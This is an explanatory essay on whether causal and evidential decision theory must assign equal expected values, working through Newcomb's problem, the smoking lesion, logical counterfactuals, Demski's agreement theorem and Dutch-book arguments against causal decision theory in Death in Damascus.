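# Must causal and evidential decision theory agree on expected values? What the answer requires of a theory of counterfactuals

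## What do causal and evidential expected values measure?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among acts when it is unsure of their outcomes. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, we multiply how much the agent wants each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results. Since the 1970s philosophers have disagreed about which probability to use. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of an outcome given that the agent performs the act, so the sum measures how welcome the news of the act would be. Causal decision theorists use the probability that the outcome would follow if the agent performed the act, so the sum measures what the act would achieve.

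In everyday choices, causal and evidential expected values match. In a few famous puzzles they differ, and most of the literature is about which one the agent should then follow. Since 2017, the AI researcher Abram Demski has been asking instead whether a rational agent's two values could differ at all.

### Two formulas

Write U for the agent's utility and Act for whatever it does. The evidential value of an act *a* is

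edt(a) = E(U | Act = a) = Σ P(o | Act = a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. To work it out, the agent adds "I do *a*" to its beliefs, as if a reliable informant had just told it so, and lets every other belief shift to fit. If the agent gives *a* probability zero, the conditional probability is undefined and so is edt(a).

The counterfactual value is

cdt(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) · U(o),

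where a □→ o stands for "if the agent did *a*, *o* would result". Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, take this general form from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper and treat the arrow as a blank that rival theories fill in differently. They also point out that the philosopher James Joyce proved a theorem deriving expected-utility maximisation from axioms about preference and belief, and that the theorem leaves the arrow open. So the axioms alone won't settle whether cdt(a) and edt(a) have to match.

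In *Causal decision theories*, Yudkowsky contrasts the two kinds of "if" with a pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Anyone who knows that Kennedy died of gunshot wounds accepts "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did." Anyone who thinks Oswald acted alone rejects "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have." With the first "if", we revise our beliefs about the actual past, and with the second, we imagine changing one event and work out what would have happened afterward.

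For most acts, the choice of "if" makes no difference. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who thinks she is 90% likely to pass an exam if she studies and 20% likely if she doesn't. If she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she has a fun evening instead, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. The evidential value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. If studying causes the whole difference between 90% and 20%, the counterfactual values are also 0.1 and −0.6. But if part of that difference exists only because conscientious people both study and do well in exams, the evidential and counterfactual values differ, because learning that she will study gives her evidence that she is conscientious, which studying wouldn't make her.

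The formula for cdt(a) leaves open which facts stay fixed when the agent imagines doing *a*. Classical causal decision theorists add the assumption that a free choice makes no counterfactual difference to anything that isn't in its future. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) separates this assumption from the formula itself. Judea Pearl's theory of causal graphs makes the assumption precise. Each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. To suppose that the agent does *a*, we cut the arrows into the node for the act, set the node to *a*, and recompute only what lies downstream. The classical value is then E(U | do(Act = a)), where "do" means that the act is set in this way.

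Yudkowsky and Soares keep the formula but drop the assumption in their functional decision theory. They perform the surgery on a node for the output of the agent's decision procedure, regarded as a mathematical function, so everything that depends on that function changes too, including another person's accurate prediction of its output. From here on, "broad causal decision theory" means any theory that ranks acts by cdt(a), whatever counterfactuals it uses. "Classical causal decision theory" means the version that holds fixed everything the act does not physically cause.

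### Newcomb's problem in numbers

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case in 1960. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

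Let a dollar be worth one unit of utility. On learning that it takes one box, the agent should be 99% sure that the box is full; on learning that it takes both, 1% sure. So

edt(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

edt(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

(Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure when they discuss the evidential agent, but their own assumptions give $990,000.)

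A classical causal decision theorist reasons that taking a box can't change what is already in it. The calculation needs one number, the probability *p* that the opaque box is full, and uses the same *p* for both acts. That number depends on what the agent expects of itself. If it gives probability *q* to taking one box, then p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q). An agent that is evenly split has q = ½ and p = ½, and so

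cdt(one box) = ½ × 1,000,000 = 500,000

cdt(both boxes) = ½ × 1,001,000 + ½ × 1,000 = 501,000.

Other starting beliefs move both figures a long way but never the gap between them:

| Probability the agent gives to taking one box | cdt(one box) | cdt(both boxes) | edt(one box) | edt(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 892,000 | 893,000 | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 990,000 | 11,000 |
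| 0.1 | 108,000 | 109,000 | 990,000 | 11,000 |

In the middle row, each pair of values averages to 500,500, which is what the undecided agent expects to receive. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about how to divide that expectation between the acts.

The chapter reports that more than fifty years of argument about the right choice have produced no consensus. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million. Two-boxers ask us to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever she sees, she will advise taking both, so the agent already knows what the better-informed advice would be. Two-boxers compare the rich one-boxers to people who fly business class, who are also richer on average, but not because buying the ticket made them rich.

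It would be easy to conclude that only the ranking matters and that the sizes of the values are bookkeeping. An example of Yudkowsky's shows otherwise. Suppose two thirds of people take one box, so that a classical agent enters the problem thinking the opaque box is two-thirds likely to be full. Its winnings are taxable at 50%, but for a $900 fee it can have them tax-free. With a good chance of a taxable million in view, the fee looks like a bargain. The agent takes both boxes and pays. If the predictor saw this coming and left the opaque box empty, the agent ends up with $100, when it could have had $500 by taking both boxes and skipping the fee. A causal decision theorist can defend taking both boxes and still be embarrassed by the fee, which the agent paid because its estimate of its own winnings was wrong. (Yudkowsky goes on to discuss repairs in which the agent takes note of its first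 inclination and recalculates.)

A broad causal decision theorist need not accept the expected values of 500,000 and 501,000. In functional decision theory, the prediction varies with the output of the agent's decision function, and Yudkowsky and Soares get 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. These counterfactual values equal the evidential ones, though they are derived differently.

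### When the agent is a program

That route depends on logical counterfactuals, which did not have to be defined for the Oswald example. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) introduces them with two identical deterministic programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A physical counterfactual changes what one machine does while the other still cooperates with some fixed probability *p*. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so the program defects. But this calculation includes cases where the two outputs differ, which is impossible for identical deterministic programs with identical inputs. A logical counterfactual changes the algorithm's output wherever it runs, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

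The difficulty is in supposing that a deterministic program returns a different output from the one it actually returns on a given input. That supposition is false in the same way that 6288 + 1048 = 3159 is false. An agent that knows all the consequences of its own source code gives it probability zero, so conditioning on it means dividing zero by zero. Reasoning by proof works even less well, because in ordinary logic a false premise implies everything.

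Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how this can fail badly in the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a short program that searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I output 5, the universe outputs *x*; and if I output 10, the universe outputs *y*". If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it outputs 5; otherwise it outputs 10. The universe is another short program, which outputs the amount the agent took. The agent looks safe because it takes 10 by default and it seems that no proof could exist that 5 is better.

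Given enough time to search, the agent takes the $5. Let S be the sentence of that form in which *x* is 5 and *y* is 0: if the agent takes the $5 it ends up with 5, and if it takes the $10 it ends up with nothing. If a proof of S existed, the agent would find it, compare 5 with 0, and output 5. The universe would then output 5, which makes the first half of S true. The second half would also be true, because its premise, that the agent outputs 10, would be false. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent's own formal system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "a proof of S would make S true" also proves S, so the proof exists and the agent finds it.

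Every step is valid, and S is true because the agent never outputs 10. But the agent needed to know what would have happened if it had output 10, and S doesn't establish that. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and they call the more general problem spurious counterfactuals. The agent avoids an act because it expects the act to go badly, and that expectation holds up only because the agent avoids the act.

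They admit that the example is slightly rigged, since finding a proof of this kind makes the agent output 5. An agent that looks for the shortest proofs first, whichever act they concern, does take the $10 in this simple universe. But if the universe is rewritten so that it behaves identically but is harder to analyse, the shortest proof is spurious again. The error can also make an act look better than it is. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low". Arithmetic proves that it doesn't output "Medium", and therefore that outputting "Medium" would earn the top prize. Any other consequence of outputting "Medium" can be proved in the same way.

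A little uncertainty about which action the agent will take avoids the division by zero, but it doesn't make the answers sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it will go left and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Conditional on going right, it expects to be insane and expects the consequences of that. If it always goes left only because of this expectation, something has gone wrong, even though nothing is wrong with any of its conditional probabilities.

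Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory formalisation of logical counterfactuals existed. Two years later, Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that would turn an agent's beliefs into beliefs about a world where some false mathematical sentence is true. They had no definition of one, so they worked from a graph, given in advance, of which things depend on which computations. This gap is a large part of why people are interested in whether cdt(a) must equal edt(a). An uncertain agent already has conditional probabilities, and if counterfactual expected values must match the values computed from them, those probabilities provide a good part of the missing theory.

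### Bets, and uncertainty about mathematics

Demski's main argument for a match is that a bookmaker can profit from an agent whose two values differ. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used arguments of this kind to defend the laws of probability. Suppose someone gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. She will regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both for $1.20, exactly one of them pays, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. The bookmaker only needs to know her prices to arrange this. Philosophers call a set of bets a Dutch book if the agent finds each bet acceptable when the bookmaker offers it, but the bets together guarantee her a loss.

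Applied strictly, the standard is too demanding for any agent that reasons about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then under the laws of probability an agent must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, because every logical truth has probability one. A bookmaker who had computed the digit could take money from anyone less certain. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) relaxes the standard for agents with limited time to think. It treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical claim pays $1 if the claim is true. The prices satisfy the paper's criterion if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time (a usual mark of feasible computation) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss, so the agent may still lose some money to clever bookmakers.

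Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable procedure meets the criterion, and that its prices behave sensibly in many respects. For distant digits of π that it has no quick way to work out, it eventually gives each possible value a probability of about 10%. The procedure is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run. It is attractive for decision theory because such a reasoner can know its own source code without yet knowing what the code will output. It can then give several acts a probability above zero, so edt(a) is defined for each of them. Those values may still be bad. Demski and Garrabrant warn that giving up logical omniscience does not by itself solve the five-and-ten problem.

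The logical induction work distinguishes a criterion, which is a standard that a set of prices may meet or fail, from an algorithm, which is one way of meeting it. Decision theory has a similar distinction that is easy to miss. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that a formula such as "choose the act with the highest E(U | Act = a)" can serve as a constraint on an agent's valuations, as advice on how to build them, or as a procedure to run step by step. Academic philosophers mostly treat a decision theory as a norm whose advice must be good for every agent, including agents who rarely take it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI research nonprofit where Yudkowsky, Soares and Garrabrant wrote these papers, more often picture an agent that is itself the procedure.

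The difference matters here because an agent that runs classical causal decision theory, and knows that it does, can work out that it will take both boxes. It then gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so edt(one box) is undefined and can't be compared with the causal expected value. But a norm also has to apply to an agent that is still undecided. For that agent all four expected values are defined, so the causal and evidential values can still disagree.

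### Must the numbers match?

The founders of causal decision theory hold that causal and evidential expected values can rightly differ, because they measure different things. The chapter names Gibbard and Harper, David Lewis and Joyce as the theory's classic authors. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the view with an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learned that she took the $1, we would guess that she had a reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had taken it on this ordinary afternoon, with no such buyer around, she would just have been $99 worse off. Learning that someone did something also gives us evidence about why she did it, and a causal decision theorist wants to leave that evidence out of the act's expected value.

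Yudkowsky and Soares reject the classical advice in Newcomb's problem but agree with the classical authors here. They imagine a world in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. With suitable numbers, the evidential expected values are the same as in Newcomb's problem, 990,000 for abstaining and 11,000 for smoking. A functional decision theorist still smokes, because the lesion, unlike a prediction, doesn't depend on what her decision procedure outputs. So using logical counterfactuals doesn't guarantee that the resulting expected values match the evidential ones.

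Evidential decision theorists would drop cdt(a). Richard Jeffrey gave their theory its classic statement in *The Logic of Decision*, and according to the chapter, part of its appeal is that it needs no concept of causation, which is much harder to define than conditional probability. More recently, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has defended the theory by arguing that an agent should compare the utilities it actually expects to get from each act, and that these are the conditional expectations. If that is right, a separately calculated counterfactual value is unnecessary, and it is misleading whenever it differs from the conditional expectation.

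Demski's view falls between these camps. He recounts in *CDT=EDT?* that in mid-2017 he began to examine his reasons for thinking that decision theory needs causation, and found grounds to reject all of them. He also found that evidential decision theory didn't always do what people claimed in problems like Newcomb's, and came to argue that the two theories agree in the cases that matter most. He later settled on the agreement requirement, under which cdt(a) should equal edt(a) for every act to which the agent gives a probability above zero. He still wants the agent to calculate its counterfactuals separately, mainly because an agent that takes them directly from its conditional probabilities goes wrong in a puzzle called Troll Bridge.

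The requirement that causal and evidential expected values agree does not match the distinction between physical and logical counterfactuals. In Newcomb's problem, it rules out the values that classical causal decision theory gives an undecided agent, 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing, but allows functional decision theory's 990,000 and 11,000. In the lesion case, it rules out both the classical and the functional values, provided the agent's choice would still be evidence about the lesion after the agent has accounted for everything it knows about itself.

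## Does self-knowledge make the two values equal?

In the smoking lesion, causal and evidential expected values differ because choosing to smoke is evidence of a lesion that the choice can't affect. Someone who knew whether she had the lesion would learn nothing about it from her choice. The oldest argument for agreement extends this point to an agent that knows everything that influences its choice. The choice gives such an agent no new evidence about those influences, so conditioning on an act gives the same result as intervening on it. This inference is sound, but it is less clear how much self-knowledge an agent needs and whether agents can have it.

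### Screening off

The causal graph of the smoking lesion problem has one arrow from the lesion to smoking, another from the lesion to cancer, and none between smoking and cancer. According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Smoking Lesion*, smoking and cancer are uncorrelated once we fix whether someone has the lesion.

Suppose half of all people have the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke and 90% get cancer; of the rest, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. Smoking is worth 10 and cancer −100. Then 80% of smokers have the lesion, so a smoker's chance of cancer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and an abstainer's is 0.26. So edt(smoke) = 10 − 74 = −64 and edt(abstain) = −26. To get the causal values, we cut the arrow from the lesion to smoking. The chances of having the lesion and of getting cancer are then both 50% whatever the agent does, so cdt(smoke) = 10 − 50 = −40 and cdt(abstain) = −50.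 The evidential agent therefore abstains and the causal agent smokes.

Two formulas show where the difference comes from. Summing over whether the lesion *l* is present,

P(cancer | smoke) = Σ P(cancer | smoke, *l*) · P(*l* | smoke)

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = Σ P(cancer | smoke, *l*) · P(*l*).

The two formulas differ only in the last factor. If the agent knows from a genetic test that she has the lesion, the last factor is 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent" in both formulas, and her chance of cancer is 90% whether she smokes or not. Smoking is then worth −80 and abstaining −90 on either theory. Philosophers say that the lesion screens off smoking from cancer. In any causal graph, an agent that knows the state of every direct cause of its act likewise gets equal values from conditioning and from intervening.

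### Urges and decisions

Few smokers have had a genetic test, but in 1982 the philosopher Ellery Eells proposed that they may not need one. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) describes Eells's "tickle defence" of evidential decision theory, in which the gene makes people smoke by giving them an urge for a cigarette. A person can notice this urge without knowing anything about her genes. If the urge lies on the path between the gene and smoking, it screens off smoking from cancer just as well as the gene does.

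To put this in numbers, let 90% of people with the lesion feel the urge, and 10% of people without it. Let 87.5% of those who feel it smoke, and 12.5% of the others. These figures reproduce the smoking rates above, but now what the agent notices about herself makes a large difference:

| What the agent knows | edt(smoke) | edt(abstain) | cdt(smoke) | cdt(abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about urge or lesion | −64 | −26 | −40 | −50 |
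| She feels the urge | −72 | −82 | −72 | −82 |
| She feels no urge | −8 | −18 | −8 | −18 |
| She has the lesion | −80 | −90 | −80 | −90 |

Feeling the urge is bad news, but it is equally bad whether or not she then gives in, so she may as well smoke.

The defence works only if the lesion influences smoking only through the urge. Suppose the lesion also weakens self-control without anyone noticing, so that among people who feel the urge, 90% of those with the lesion smoke, compared with 50% of those without it. For an agent who feels the urge, the causal values are still −72 for smoking and −82 for abstaining, but the evidential values are about −75 and −61, so an agent who follows evidential decision theory abstains again.

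Demski finds it hard to see how an agent who follows either theory, and so chooses by calculating expected utilities, could end up in the smoking lesion problem. If the lesion changes what she wants, it changes the utilities she puts into the calculation, so she has some access to its effects. If it makes her depart from the calculation, she isn't fully following the theory. Causal decision theorists can answer that their norm also covers people who don't know their own motives, and that the values do differ for those people, but this doesn't rebut Demski's point about ideal agents.

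In Richard Jeffrey's version, the self-knowledge comes later, once the agent has made up its mind. As Vassend reports it, an agent in Newcomb's problem should condition on having decided on an option. A decision is "ratifiable" if the act still looks best to an agent who has made that decision but not yet carried it out. If the predictor foresaw the decision, an agent who has decided to take one box should expect the opaque box to be full, and switching to both boxes would add $1,000 without emptying it. An agent who has decided to take both should expect the opaque box to be empty, so switching to one box would cost $1,000. Only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable, so Jeffrey's evidential agent follows the causal advice. Philosophers disagree about whether rational decisions have to be ratifiable. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, argues against versions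 of both theories that require it.

### Demski's result for mixed strategies

Demski turned these ideas into a theorem about causal graphs. He thought much of the informal argument about the two theories was careless, because people gave the causal agent a causal graph and the evidential agent a set of probabilities without checking that the two could describe the same situation. In his set-up, both agents get the same graph. Each chooses a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to every act, such as "smoke with probability 0.99 and abstain with probability 0.01", and then picks an act at random with those probabilities. The graph has one node for the choice of strategy and another for the act.

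The theorem has four conditions:

- An act may have more than a small probability ε only if no other act has a higher expected value. The evidential agent uses edt(a) for this comparison and the causal agent uses cdt(a).
- Every act has a probability of at least ε. This is a form of exploration, and it keeps edt(a) defined.
- When the agent evaluates its acts, it already knows which mixed strategy it will choose. This is Jeffrey's ratifiability, applied to strategies.
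- The act has no direct cause except the choice of strategy. Demski calls this implementability.

Under these conditions, the two theories allow exactly the same mixed strategies. The strategy may have hidden causes, such as lesions, but the agent knows the strategy, and those causes can affect the act only through it. The strategy therefore screens off the act from everything upstream, so edt(a) = cdt(a). If an agent knows it smokes with probability 0.99 and then finds itself abstaining, it has learned the outcome of a random draw but nothing about its genes.

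It matters that this agent compares acts rather than strategies. If it compared "I choose a strategy heavy on smoking" with "I choose a strategy light on smoking", the choice of strategy could be evidence of the lesion, and the two theories could disagree again. Demski considered this objection and replied that an agent can't both know its strategy and condition on having chosen a different one, since the other choice would have probability zero. The reply is correct, but it shows how heavily the proof relies on ratifiability, a condition an agent doesn't meet while it is still wondering which strategy it will choose.

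Demski also sketched a version for agents whose self-knowledge is slightly imperfect. The agent may be unsure of its strategy, but it must rule out any strategy in which the logarithm of some act's probability differs from its true value by more than ε. Its choice must also vary continuously with its beliefs. In the lesion case, with ε = 0.01, learning which act it performs can change the odds of having the lesion by a factor of at most about 1.02. Starting from even odds, the chance of a lesion rises to no more than 50.5%, which lowers expected utility by about 0.4, far less than the 10 that smoking adds. The difference between the two values approaches zero as ε does.

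Implementability is harder to defend. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), Demski calls it the "hardest one to swallow" of his remaining assumptions. It requires the agent's randomisation to work like the coin toss in a well-run medical trial, where nothing that affects the patients' health also affects who gets the drug. The agent from *Embedded Agency* that would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits fails this condition. It may know its decision perfectly, but the cosmic ray can also cause the act, so going right is still evidence of damage. Knowing one's decision is therefore not enough to make the two values equal if something other than the decision can cause the act.

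Demski bases his case for the assumption on learning. An agent that repeatedly faces similar situations should not keep counterfactuals that it could systematically correct from experience. But Demski concedes that his arguments support implementability only in the sense that they support agreement itself, and that none of them is conclusive. They also apply only to acts the agent keeps taking, because once it gives up an act, it gets no more experience with which to correct its counterfactuals about that act.

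### Newcomb's problem with a weaker predictor

Self-knowledge can lead an evidential agent to take both boxes even when the predictor has a good record, though people often assume otherwise. Suppose a predictor reads people's inclinations. Half of the players are inclined to take one box and half to take both, and 99% of each group follow their inclination. The predictor fills the opaque box for everyone inclined to take only that box, and for nobody else. His predictions are therefore right 99% of the time, and someone who knows only this record gets the usual evidential values of 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both.

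Suppose that the players can sense their own inclinations as well as the predictor can. A player inclined to take one box knows that the opaque box is full, so taking it alone is worth 1,000,000 and taking both is worth 1,001,000. A player inclined to take both knows that it is empty, so taking it alone is worth 0 and taking both is worth 1,000. Either way, an evidential decision theorist tells her to take both boxes. As with the smoker's urge, once she knows her inclination, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box.

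According to Demski, an evidential agent sees a prediction as correlated with its act only if the predictor has information about the act that the agent lacks. A perfect predictor has such information because he knows how even the agent's random draws will come out, so the evidential agent takes one box. If the predictor knows no more about the act than the agent does, the agent takes both. The predictor's success rate across the whole population doesn't settle whether he knows more than the agent.

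The classical causal values can therefore satisfy the agreement requirement. Suppose the agent will decide by tossing a fair coin, and the predictor, who knows this but can't foresee the toss, fills the box with probability one half. Then edt(one box) = 500,000 and edt(both boxes) = 501,000. These are the classical values for an agent equally likely to take one box or both, and the requirement ruled them out when the agent's act was 99% reliable evidence about the box. If broad causal decision theorists' counterfactual values must equal the evidential ones, then, as Demski accepts, they too must take both boxes against this predictor, even if they use logical counterfactuals.

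This result is awkward for anyone who hoped that better counterfactuals would lead to one-boxing. Demski embraced it when he published the theorem. He thought a highly introspective agent had basically one notion of counterfactual available, and that this agent would usually take both boxes in realistic versions of Newcomb's problem and defect in the prisoner's dilemma. He wanted to get better outcomes by other means, such as bargaining or choosing a policy before making any observations.

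He also said that little of this was new to philosophers, who knew the tickle defence but still distinguished the two theories because people can fail at introspection. He doubted that advanced AI systems would have the same trouble. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion without relying on introspection. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* discusses the view that a deliberating agent should treat its acts as evidentially independent of the past. If so, even evidential decision theorists should take both boxes.

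### Can conditioning reproduce all causal reasoning?

Vassend argues that self-knowledge can't make the two values equal, using an example without a predictor or lesion. A computer usually works but sometimes freezes. Its owner has no technical skill and no repair shop nearby. She should leave it alone, because leaving it alone won't change how well it works and tinkering will probably make it worse. Vassend claims that an evidential decision theorist can't accept both parts of this reason.

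He models the computer as a small causal system. One part is in either of two states, with roughly equal probability. Another part usually copies it, and the machine works exactly when the two match, which happens, say, 90% of the time. If the owner forces the copying part into a fixed state, she breaks its link with the other part, and the chance of a match falls to about 50%. For a causal decision theorist, the machine has a 90% chance of working if it is left undisturbed, even if the owner goes to the cinema instead.

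For an evidential decision theorist, the overall chance must be a weighted average of the chances conditional on each act. If the owner thinks she is 20% likely to tinker, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Learning that she has gone to the cinema raises it to 0.9, so going to the cinema is evidentially relevant. The evidential decision theorist can't fix this by conditioning on a common cause of the act and the outcome, because there isn't one.

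Vassend's proof has a gap. He doesn't want to assume that agents assign probabilities to their own acts, so he requires only that some assignment be consistent with the rest of their beliefs. But one possible assignment gives tinkering a probability of zero. Since he also allows conditional probabilities for acts of probability zero, an owner who is certain that she won't touch the computer can accept both halves of the reason without contradiction. The two conflict only if she might tinker, and in that case 0.82 seems reasonable, because she should be less confident that the computer will work next week.

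Vassend thinks this is a real drawback. If the computer has malfunctioned about once every three weeks, the owner would naturally give it a two-thirds chance of getting through the next week, and he finds it strange that she should first have to estimate what she will do. An evidential decision theorist can reply that the record shows how the computer behaves when nobody tinkers with it, and so gives her the probability conditional on leaving it alone, which is the one she needs for her decision.

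Vassend grants that if we add the owner's act to the graph, with an arrow into the part she might force, the conditional probabilities of success equal the causal ones. Both are 0.9 for leaving the computer alone and about 0.5 for either way of tinkering. This equality is what matters for the agreement requirement, but Vassend objects that the owner can only work out the conditional probabilities by reasoning causally from the undisturbed system to the disturbed one. If evidential decision theorists may do that, he says, they could also stipulate that a smoker's conditional chance of cancer equals the causal one, and the two theories would no longer differ.

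The two cases differ, though. In the lesion example, 74% of smokers who know nothing of their urges or genes get cancer, and an agent who put the figure at 50% would be misreading her evidence. In the computer example, nothing influences both the owner's choice and the machine, so the causal probabilities are also the correct conditional probabilities. Vassend may be right that the owner needs causal reasoning to find them, but Demski can accept that, since he requires only that the results match.

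### An argument without self-knowledge

A conversation with another researcher weakened Demski's confidence. Afterward, he added a warning to his theorem that its framework could not express XOR Blackmail, a puzzle in which whether a threatening letter arrives depends on how the agent would respond to it. He had expected to dismiss the cases his framework left out, because he thought an agent has no good source for causal beliefs it can't test by experiment. But in this puzzle the intuitive causal verdict didn't look like wishful thinking to him, even though an evidential agent couldn't learn it by experimenting. In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), he also doubted his habit of keeping counterfactuals simple and leaving every hard case to updateless reasoning. He now thought an argument from bets came closer to the true justification for agreement than the one from causal graphs.

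The argument from bets grew out of a simpler one by Paul Christiano, which makes no assumption about introspection. In *EDT vs CDT* (2018), Christiano considers an agent choosing between two options. Whichever it picks, it will then expect the outcomes that are probable given that it picked that option, not those that are probable under an intervention, so he sees no reason for the latter to affect the choice. By this argument, the smoker who can't sense her urge should compare −64 with −26 and abstain.

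A causal decision theorist will reply that the −64 includes the harm from a lesion she either already has or doesn't, and that Christiano has assumed that such news should count. Christiano acknowledged a different difficulty in *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018), that evidential decision theory can involve conditioning on the impossible. Demski describes his betting argument as a way of formalizing Christiano's reasoning. If the argument works, an agent whose two values differ will lose money by its own calculations, whether or not it understands why it chooses as it does.

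## How can bets exploit an agent whose two values differ?

Demski saw that a causal agent of the kind Christiano criticised can have two prices for the same bet. While the agent is choosing, it prices the bet by its counterfactuals. Before and after the choice, it prices the bet by its ordinary conditional probabilities, because it then treats its own act like any other fact about the world. If the two prices differ, a bookmaker can sell the agent the bet at the higher price and buy it back at the lower one.

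Demski published two schemes of this kind. In the 2019 scheme, the bookmaker sells the agent a bet during the choice and buys it back afterward. In the 2020 scheme, he sells the bet before the choice and buys it back during the choice. The 2020 scheme is more important because it works for any decision in which cdt(a) and edt(a) differ for an act the agent might take.

### An appointment with Death

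The first scheme uses Death in Damascus, a dilemma from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew they were due to meet in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper then suppose that the man knows how Death works. Death carries an appointment book based on reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in at the stated time.

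Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let the predictions be perfect. If the man gives probability *q* to going to Aleppo, he must also give probability *q* to the book saying Aleppo. A classical causal decision theorist holds the entry fixed, so

cdt(Aleppo) = 10(1 − *q*)

cdt(Damascus) = 10*q*.

Both evidential values are 0, since Death will be waiting wherever the man goes.

A man who is 80% sure he will go to Aleppo values it at 2 and Damascus at 8, so he decides to stay in Damascus. Once he is fairly sure he will stay, Aleppo looks better again. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, calls the traditional solutions to such problems unstable for this reason. The two cities look equally good only when he thinks he is equally likely to end up in either (*q* = ½), and each is then worth 5. At that point he is certain he will die, yet he values each city as if it gave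 him an even chance of surviving.

This can lead him to choose badly even without a bookmaker. The philosopher Arif Ahmed lets the man pay a small fee to leave the decision to a coin toss that Death can't predict. With a fee of 1, the coin is worth ½ × 10 − 1 = 4, and without it the man is sure to die. But as Schwarz explains in *Dicing with death*, an undecided causal agent already gives himself a 50% chance of surviving in either city, so he seems to have no reason to pay. He may also pay for things that can't help him. According to *New paper* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Levinstein and Soares's work, a causal agent will give up arbitrary amounts of utility in a "pointless flight from Death". The amount is limited with the numbers used here, but a man who is nearly sure that the book lists Damascus would still pay almost 10 for the camel.

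### Selling during the choice

Demski describes his first scheme in *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019). As the man chooses a city, the bookmaker lets him add a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. The man now has four options: stay, run, stay and bet, or run and bet. Because the bet is part of his choice, he evaluates it using his counterfactuals, which give him a 50% chance of survival. He expects a profit of ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he takes the bet.

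Suppose he runs. Before he learns anything else, the bookmaker offers him 0.5 now in return for his promise to pay 3 if he survives. The man knows he has gone to Aleppo, so he is certain that Death is there too. He accepts because he thinks the promise will cost him nothing. Even if he survived, the two payments of 3 would cancel. He has paid 1 and received 0.5, so he loses 0.5 whatever happens. The same is true if he stays in Damascus.

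But the man might refuse a bet that he knows he will undo at a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, raise this problem for a simpler scheme, in which a seller charges a fee for reversing a purchase and a buyer who foresees the reversal may not buy at all. Demski avoids the problem by having the bookmaker make the second offer whether or not the man accepts the first. By the man's counterfactuals, the second deal will cost him ½ × 3 − 0.5 = 1, and he can't stop his later self from accepting it. He still expects to gain 0.5 from the side bet, so he expects to lose 0.5 overall if he takes it and 1 if he doesn't. In fact he would have gained by refusing the side bet, because he would have collected the bookmaker's 0.5 and died before owing anything.

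Ahmed had constructed a similar trap, called Psycho Insurance, which Schwarz discusses. An agent can press a button. Pressing it costs her $1 if a reliable predictor expected her to press it, and earns her $1 if he expected her not to. Afterward, she can bet that the predictor was right, winning $0.50 if he was and losing $1.50 if he wasn't. If she presses the button and then bets, she loses $0.50 either way. Yet if she thinks the predictor probably expected her to press, and knows she will take the bet, pressing has a higher causal value than not pressing.

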